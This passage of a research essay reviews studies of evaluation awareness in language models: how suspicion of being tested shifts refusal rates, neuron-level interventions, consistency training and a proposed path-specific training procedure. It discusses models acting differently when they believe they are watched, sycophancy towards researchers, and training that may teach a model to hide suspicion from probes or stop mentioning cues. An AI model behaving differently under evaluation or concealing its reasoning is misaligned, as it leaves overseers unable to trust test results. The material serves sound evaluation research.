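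They recorded whether the model returned to its own preference and whether it said, when asked, that somebody had inserted text. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9–35% of the insertions that opposed its preference, depending on their location, and never wrongly flagged its own text. When the inserted text was in its reasoning, the model returned to its own preference 48.6% of the time. With stronger prompting, it could detect 95% of those insertions.

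Noticing and resisting were nearly unrelated across models (correlation 0.08). Style mismatches mainly made models notice, while preference mismatches mainly made them resist. A researcher therefore can't confirm that an insertion worked by checking that the model didn't complain about it.

Inserted suspicion might therefore seem to have little effect for two reasons. The model may simply discard the inserted thought. Or it may take the tampering as a sign of a test, in which case the harmless comparison sentences would also arouse suspicion, and subtracting one condition from the other would cancel part of the effect. Wang and colleagues found above-chance detection in only four of their eight models, so neither explanation necessarily applies to most of the models Knecht and colleagues used. Removal avoids foreign text because the model writes every word, but it keeps only the runs that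 eventually finish without mentioning a test, and those may be unusual in other ways.

### Models may not believe what they are told

Telling a model that it is deployed doesn't fully remove its suspicion that it is being tested. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, told several models that they were deployed, showed them a programming request, and asked whether it was an evaluation. The models still put the probability of evaluation between 15% and 55%. The probability was 13 to 27 percentage points higher when the request was written in the style of an AI researcher, with technical vocabulary and citations, than when it was written in ordinary language. Asking the question probably raises these figures, as it does in other studies of this kind, but the models were still far from the certainty about deployment that the tester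 wanted to create.

In the lock question, suppose a statement about deployment lowers the chance that the model suspects a test from 80% to 40% in the multiple-choice layout. The model's refusal rate then falls from 39% to 27% (0.15 + 0.30 × 0.4). If the tester assumes that suspicion has fallen to 20%, the free-text level, she will estimate the layout's effect through belief at 12 points instead of the true 18.

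Baek and colleagues also question what a steering direction represents. In GPT-OSS-20B, they picked out internal features related to pleasing an evaluator and others related to avoiding detection. Steering with either kind improved the model's ability to tell researchers' writing from ordinary users' by about the same amount. Fine-tuning on sycophantic answers also improved this ability, significantly in three of four models.

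They conclude that current methods can't separate a wish to please researchers from a plan to deceive them. That distinction matters less for our criterion than for theirs. If a model refuses more because it thinks a researcher is watching and wants to please her, the effect still passes through its belief, and the refusal rate still misleads the tester. Steering becomes a problem when it makes the model eager to please regardless of who is asking. The change in refusals would then include sycophancy towards ordinary users, which would remain even if the model were certain nobody was testing it.

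### Neurons that carry both suspicion and refusal

The experiment closest to a path-by-path measurement is in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026). They looked for the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences in which a model wrote that it might be being tested and the other sentences in the same reasoning. They then held those neurons at their average value from the other sentences, both while the model processed the prompt and while it generated text. Holding 5,000 neurons fixed reduced the share of responses that mentioned possible testing from 12.6–51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark, to at most 1.4%. Holding random neurons fixed had little effect.

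In QwQ-32B, refusals also fell, even on questions where the model voiced no suspicion with or without the intervention. Holding 30,000 neurons fixed lowered the refusal rate on those questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, while holding random neurons fixed lowered it to 54.5%. The removal of sentences voicing suspicion can't explain that drop, because the responses to these questions had none.

Feng and colleagues found part of the explanation in what the neurons write into the network. Each active neuron adds its own fixed pattern to the network's running state, and for many of these neurons the pattern partly lies along a *refusal direction*, a direction in the activations that separates refusing from complying. So they repeated the intervention without its push along that direction. If Δ is the change that the original intervention makes to a layer's output, and r is the refusal direction scaled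 to length 1, the new change is

$$\Delta' = \Delta - (r \cdot \Delta)\,r.$$

The term they subtract is the part of Δ that points along r. Under the new intervention, the model still stopped voicing suspicion, but about half of the lost refusals came back. Comparing the refusal rates with no intervention, the original one and the new one let Feng and colleagues divide the drop into three parts:

| Part of the drop in refusals | Share |
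|---|---|
| The neurons' push along the refusal direction | 48–57% |
| Other changes, in runs that would have voiced suspicion | 4–10% |
| Other changes, in runs that wouldn't have | 39–47% |

The second row is an upper limit on the effect of the missing sentences, because those runs may also lose unstated suspicion. Its margin of error includes zero, which fits Knecht and colleagues' finding that the sentences themselves have little effect. The third row is also an upper limit, on the effect of unstated suspicion, because it includes any other internal changes.

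Whether the first row can be subtracted as a side effect depends on why the neurons become active. If they become active because the model suspects a test, their push towards refusal is the arrow from belief to behaviour, which the criterion forbids. If they become active because the request is dangerous, the push is ordinary caution. Feng and colleagues' intervention removes both effects, since it holds the neurons at an average whatever made them active.

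Comparing this result with Abdelnabi and Salem's suggests that such mixtures are a serious problem. They also steered QwQ, and steering it away from test awareness made it *less* willing to carry out harmful tasks. When Feng and colleagues suppressed the neurons linked to suspicion, the same model refused less. The tasks and methods differ, but if both interventions had changed only the model's belief that it was being tested, we probably wouldn't see opposite results. Perhaps the first mainly removed the thought that nothing in the scenario was real, and the second mainly removed the thought that somebody was checking for dangerous answers.

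Substituting activations from the free-text version of the same question would avoid part of this difficulty. A question about locks is equally dangerous in both layouts, so caution about its content should contribute about the same amount before and after the substitution, and only the effects of the layout would differ.

That still leaves the layout's effect on the task. If the neurons also encode that the prompt asks for a letter, the substitution could remove that effect too. The tester would then measure a refusal rate of 16% instead of 21% and attribute all 23 points to suspicion.

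She can catch the most obvious errors by checking that the altered model still replies with a letter and still answers harmless questions correctly. Feng and colleagues' models kept their accuracy on tests of general ability, but strong steering made Qwen3-32B return empty responses in some of Heidari and colleagues' experiments, and a careless grader might count an empty response as a refusal. For a subtler check, she can apply the substitution to prompts in both layouts that state outright that the model must answer with one letter and that a named examiner is testing it. The layout should then add little to the model's suspicion, so a large change in refusals would suggest that the substituted activations carry something besides the belief.

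## Can training remove the forbidden route and keep the permitted one?

A developer who finds that her model refuses more often when it suspects a test will probably want to train that effect away. Training may also have helped create it. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports that fine-tuning made a model much less likely to call a scenario an evaluation when asked, and that later reinforcement learning partly reversed the drop. A model that recognizes tests more often won't necessarily behave differently in them, but training can reward it for doing so.

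### When an optimal model would react to a test

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to check for such a reason in a causal graph. A *policy* is a rule for making decisions. It responds to a variable if changing the variable would change the decision in at least one situation. The variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it. To check for one, we delete the arrow into the decision from any observation that gives no useful information about the reward beyond what the other observations give. A response incentive is possible only if a chain of arrows still leads from the variable to the decision.

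In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school applicants attend, and the school affects their grades, but gender doesn't. The best predictor therefore ignores gender and responds to race, even though only gender is an input. They prove that a sensitive attribute has a response incentive exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to it.

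For the lock question, the attribute is the actual setting (E), and the model sees only the prompt. Suppose strict graders score test prompts during training and lenient ones score prompts from real use. Answering earns 1 point from a lenient grader and loses 1 point with a strict one, and refusing earns nothing. If 80% of multiple-choice prompts and 20% of free-form prompts go to strict graders, answering is worth

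$$\text{multiple-choice: } 0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6, \qquad \text{free-form: } 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6.$$

The optimal policy refuses every multiple-choice version and answers every free-form one. It would do the same if the shares were 51% and 49%, so a tiny difference in grading can produce opposite behaviour.

*Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) describes this kind of amplification in hiring. Applicants with maths degrees pass a test 51% of the time and those with statistics degrees 49%, and 80% of the men but only 20% of the women studied maths. The actual pass rates of men and women therefore differ by 1.2 percentage points. A predictor that can only output "pass" or "fail", and is scored on how often it is correct, does best by predicting that all the mathematicians pass and all the statisticians fail, which widens the gap to 60 points. If it can output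 a probability instead, and its score rewards accurate probabilities, the gap stays at 1.2 points. Reinforcement learning pushes language models towards an optimal policy, though they seldom reach one.

Even if training grades every prompt by the same standard, the actual setting can still have a response incentive, because test writers like multiple-choice layouts and a good answer to a multiple-choice question is a letter. The response-incentive test therefore flags the permitted route as well. Everitt and colleagues left a path-specific version of the test to future work, and Ashurst and colleagues supply one. Their theorem concerns predictors for which the effect along the chosen paths is larger on the predictions than on the training labels. Under a given causal graph, such a predictor can be optimal only if one of those paths reaches the prediction through a feature that helps the predictor.

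The theorem can't be used to predict whether a model will use its suspicion that it is being tested, though. The model infers that suspicion from the prompt, so it adds no information to the prompt. An optimal policy could exploit a difference in grading by forming a belief that it is being tested or by learning to refuse whenever it sees four lettered options, and both would earn the same reward.

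### Objectives that leave out a path

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes changing the reward so that an agent gains nothing by using a particular path. The method is meant to protect what the paper calls *delicate* parts of the world, such as a user's political beliefs, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for.

Their simplest example is an agent that can reach an ice cream by a long path, where it melts and earns 1 point, or a short path, where it earns 10. A person blocks the short path, but the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him and collects the 10 points. Farquhar and colleagues train a different agent as follows:

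1. They mark the person's position as delicate.
2. They choose a baseline for it, here his current position on the path. More generally, they work out where he would be if the agent took some harmless default action.
3. They calculate the reward for each possible plan as though he were at the baseline position, whatever the agent does to him.
4. They train the agent to maximise this calculated reward.

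The agent no longer gains anything by pushing the person, because the short path still counts as blocked, so it takes the long one. If the person falls into the river by accident, the baseline changes to reflect that, and the agent uses the short path. The agent can respond to where he is, but it has no reason to move him.

Writing a for the agent's action, ā for the default action, Z for the delicate state and U for the reward, the objective is

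$$U(a, Z(\bar a)).$$

This has the same form as Y(1, B(0)), the refusal rate with the multiple-choice layout and the free-form belief. But in their expression the action is the cause, because they restrict what an agent's actions may influence on the way to its reward. In ours it is the outcome, because the proposal for language models restricts what may influence the model's actions.

Their method still suggests scoring every answer as though a lenient grader had received it, so that answering would earn 1 point in both layouts. The model would then have no reason to work out which grader it faced. But this changes more than we want, because an optimal model would never refuse the lock question, and the developer may have had good reasons for using strict graders. A habit the model has already learned could also survive wherever it reduces reward only slightly.

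Farquhar and colleagues give a similar warning about their own method. In a simulated article recommender, they treated users' preferences as delicate. Removing the system's incentive to change those preferences slowed their drift, but even random recommendations caused some drift, because users became more interested in whatever they saw.

### What consistency training aims at

Instead of changing what the model earns, a developer can train directly on the difference in behaviour. *Consistency training* teaches a model to respond in the same way with and without a cue. Researchers have mostly used it against sycophancy, where the cue is a hint about which answer the user prefers. They have four main methods:

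- Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) takes the model's answer to the prompt without the cue and trains the model to give that answer when the cue is present.
- Activation consistency training (ACT) matches the model's internal activations on the two prompts.
- Attention consistency training (AttCT) matches how strongly the model attends to each part of the question.
- Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) matches how often one chosen behaviour occurs and leaves the rest of the response alone.

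If we treat the multiple-choice layout as the cue, BCT would train the model to answer four lettered options with a paragraph about tension wrenches. RMCT avoids that problem because it can match refusals alone. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, sample many responses to each prompt and reward each one according to whether it moves the rate towards a reference. With p for the current refusal rate and Y for whether a response is a refusal, the reward is

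$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(Y - p).$$

In the worked example, the refusal rate on multiple-choice prompts is 0.39 and the free-form reference is 0.16. A refusal therefore earns −0.23 × 0.61 = −0.14, and an answer earns −0.23 × −0.39 = +0.09. Training keeps lowering the refusal rate until the model refuses 16% of multiple-choice prompts, although the right target is 21%.

The training method also affects whether the model keeps mentioning what influenced it. Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B to resist an argument for a wrong answer, then tested them on that cue and five others. When a cue still changed the answer to the one it favoured, the models mentioned the cue much less often after BCT. RMCT largely preserved such mentions, although GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the trained cue less. A model trained with BCT on layout might similarly still refuse because a prompt looks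 like a test, but stop saying so. Imran and colleagues leave evaluation gaming to future work.

### Four methods that suppress good and bad cues alike

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) reports the closest experiment on whether training can remove one influence and keep another. The cue is a suggested answer, such as "I believe the answer is B", not a sign of testing, so the results apply to our problem only by analogy. But a suggested answer is sometimes right, so a well-trained model would resist the wrong suggestions and still benefit from the right ones.

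Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with all four methods on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. The suggestion always came before the question, and it was correct for 239 of them. They then measured how often a wrong suggestion changed the model's answer from right to wrong, and how often a correct one changed it from wrong to right.

Every method made the models follow the trained cue less. On Gemma, BCT and RMCT removed at least three quarters of the harm from wrong suggestions, and the other two methods removed about half. On Llama, RMCT removed nearly all of it and BCT removed the least. The improvement was weaker for five types of cue that the models hadn't seen in training, such as a planted earlier answer.

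Training reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong on its own and suggested either the right answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each type of suggestion on more than half of these questions, and afterwards on far fewer. Averaged over the four methods' results, the difference between the two declines ranged from −2 to +7 percentage points, where a positive number means that correct suggestions lost more influence.

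Gupta and colleagues point out that a model can meet the objective of every one of these methods by ignoring the cue. They tried to give BCT better targets. One version used the correct answers to the training questions, keeping the model's own answer when it was right and replacing it with the suggestion when the suggestion was right. On Gemma, this preserved more of the benefit of correct suggestions but also removed less of the harm from wrong ones. The benefit still fell 1.06 times as much as the harm, and they had hoped it would fall at most half as much. On Llama, this version didn't clearly reduce the harm.

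The training also worked well when the suggestion came before the answer options, but much less well when it came after them. With the suggestion at the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of the harm on both models, and BCT made Llama slightly worse than before training. Position mattered least for Llama trained with RMCT. Varying the suggestion's position during BCT training extended the improvement to the end of the prompt, but on Llama it halved the improvement at the front.

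Training made suggestions less effective, but the parts of the network that pass them on to the answer also remained in use. Gupta and colleagues reset a few of these parts, called *attention heads*, to the values they would have had without a suggestion. This corrected 60–91% of the errors that suggestions still caused after training, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%.

The study is limited because both models are small and answered with a letter straight away, whereas BCT and RMCT were designed for models that reason before answering. Of 27 predictions that Gupta and colleagues wrote down in advance and scored, 14 held, including the prediction that every method would weaken correct suggestions.

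I also think layout may be an easier case in one respect. A model that doesn't know an answer often can't tell whether a suggestion is right, so it has little basis for following only the good ones. But it can usually tell that a prompt asks for a letter, whether or not it suspects a test. It will learn to treat layout as a request for a letter and not as a sign of a test only if training rewards that combination, and a target of 0.16 doesn't. For suggestions, Gupta and colleagues mention a more promising method from a separate study, which rewarded correct answers and made the suggestion right half the time. The models in that study kept the benefit of correct suggestions.

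### Training on several formats

Sometimes developers want format to matter less. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,842 questions so that each had multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended versions. A model that knows a fact should be able to use it in all four formats.

Before training, GLM4-9B got 12.08% of the test questions right in every format. Training on all four formats raised this share to 19.61%. Training on multiple-choice questions alone improved multiple-choice accuracy from 47.7% to 53.2% but left the share right in every format at 12.09%. The multiple-choice training used fewer examples than the full four-format training. But the share still reached 17–18% when Liu and colleagues matched the number of examples by rewriting only 30% of the questions into other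 formats, so the variety of formats itself helped.

With this training, the model still learns to give a letter in one format and a phrase in another, because each training example has an answer in the right form. Liu and colleagues also discarded questions whose answers depended on the options, which removed many cases where the format should change the answer. A developer studying refusals can't discard such cases, because how much an answer letter reveals is one legitimate reason to refuse more or less often.

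The results concern knowledge rather than suspicion. The gains on a separate benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, were also small, at most 1.2 percentage points in each format. Still, the results suggest that a developer who wants refusals to stop depending on suspicion should train on several layouts, and that improvement in one layout is poor evidence of improvement in the others.

### What a path-specific version would need

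The following untested procedure is meant to remove only the effect of layout through test belief. It combines rate matching with the substitution of activations described earlier:

1. Use a frozen copy of the original model to find the target refusal rate. With the activations that hold its test belief saved from the free-form lock question and substituted into the multiple-choice version, the copy refuses 21% of the time.
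2. Give the model in training the ordinary multiple-choice prompt, with nothing substituted, and use Imran and colleagues' reward with 0.21 as the reference instead of 0.16.
3. Reward the model for keeping its free-form refusal rate at 16%. Imran and colleagues describe an optional reward of this kind, which ties the reference rate to its starting value, though they didn't need it in their experiments.

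Telling the model in the prompt that it is deployed can't replace the substitution, since the models that Baek and colleagues told this still thought a test fairly likely. The developer should also set a separate target for each question, because a model that suspects a test can refuse more often on one question and less often on another.

Separate targets require many samples. Imran and colleagues drew 128 responses per prompt. At that sample size, an estimated refusal rate of 21% has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, which is most of the 5-point difference the procedure is supposed to preserve. Reducing the error to 1 point would take about 1,700 samples per question.

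The developer then has to check that the model still adapts to the task. It should answer with a letter when the prompt asks for one, use the options to rule out wrong answers, and refuse dangerous requests in free text as often as before. The 5-point difference between the layouts should remain. Gupta and colleagues recommend a similar check for suggested answers, because earlier researchers tested only wrong suggestions and so couldn't see that right ones had lost their influence too.

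If the training works, suspicion might no longer affect the model's refusals, or lettered options might no longer make the model suspicious. Either change would satisfy the criterion. To find out which happened, the developer could ask the model whether it thinks it is being tested, though the question itself suggests a test.

### How the training could fail

Even if the model reaches both target rates, suspicion may still affect its refusals. Before training, the refusal probability was 0.10 + 0.05T + 0.30B. Training might turn it into

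$$P(Y=1) = 0.11 - 0.10\,T + 0.25\,B.$$

The model still suspects a test in 80% of multiple-choice runs and 20% of free-form runs, and its refusal rates are 21% and 16%, respectively, exactly as the developer wanted. But the multiple-choice layout still adds 15 points to the refusal rate through suspicion (0.25 × 0.6). The model has also learned to refuse 10 points less often when it has to give a letter, so the total difference is the intended 5 points.

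The developer can expose this cancellation by splitting the layout, as before, and keeping the split versions out of training. In the table, an exam heading raises suspicion to 80% without changing the task. Listing the options in an ordinary sentence changes the task but leaves suspicion at 20%.

| Model | Lettered options | Free text | Exam heading, free-text answer | Options in a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
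| Before training | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Trained to ignore layout | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Effect of suspicion removed | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Effects cancel | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

The last two models look identical on the training layouts but very different on the new ones. This is a realistic worry, because Gupta and colleagues found that moving a suggestion to the end of a prompt undid most of the improvement from some methods. The developer should therefore vary both the signs of testing and where they appear.

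A second danger is that the saved activations represent the wrong thing. If they also contain the model's reading of the task, the target falls to 0.16 and the procedure becomes ordinary consistency training. If they contain only part of the belief, the target is too high. Suppose the substitution lowers suspicion from 80% to 50% instead of 20%. The copy then refuses 30% of the time (0.15 + 0.30 × 0.5), and training to that target leaves 9 of the 18 forbidden points in place. An audit that used the same activations would have the same error and pass the model, so the developer needs a check that doesn't depend on them, such as the new layouts in the table.

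Training can also hide the belief from the methods used to measure it. Donnelly and colleagues' model marks tests with a section sign. To stop it from also discussing those tests, they used responses that reasoned about being tested as the rejected examples in training. Penalising a model whenever a probe detected suspicion might similarly teach it to represent suspicion in a way the probe can't detect. Nobody seems to have tested this for evaluation awareness.

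The procedure above reduces the risk because it takes the saved activations from the frozen copy and rewards the trained model only for its refusal rate. Changing how the trained model represents the belief therefore doesn't increase its reward. This may not eliminate the risk, however, since Imran and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding only a model's outputs can still make its written reasoning look safer than it is.

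The forbidden effect could also move to the permitted route if the developer keeps using strict graders for tests. Ashurst and colleagues describe reviewers who value maths and statistics degrees equally, at 5 points, but add a point for men and subtract one for women. A system given only the degree learns to score maths at 5.6 and statistics at 4.4, because 80% of mathematicians are men and 80% of statisticians are women. They warn that a method which suppresses only the direct effect of gender risks shifting it onto the degree. A language model that is not allowed to act on a suspicion of being tested could likewise learn to refuse whenever a prompt asks for a letter, and an auditor who looked only at the routes would excuse the refusals as an effect of the task.

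Finally, the substitution may damage the copy that produces the targets. Suppose it makes 10% of responses empty and a careless grader counts those as refusals. The measured rate becomes 0.9 × 0.21 + 0.10 = 0.29, and the developer trains the model to refuse 8 points too often. She can detect this by substituting activations from another run of the *same* multiple-choice prompt. That shouldn't change the model's average suspicion, so the copy should still refuse 39% of the time. If 10% of its responses are empty here too, the measured rate will be 45%, and she will know that the procedure is inflating it. This check can miss damage that occurs only when the saved activations come from a different layout, so she should also read a sample of the altered responses before training on their refusal rate.
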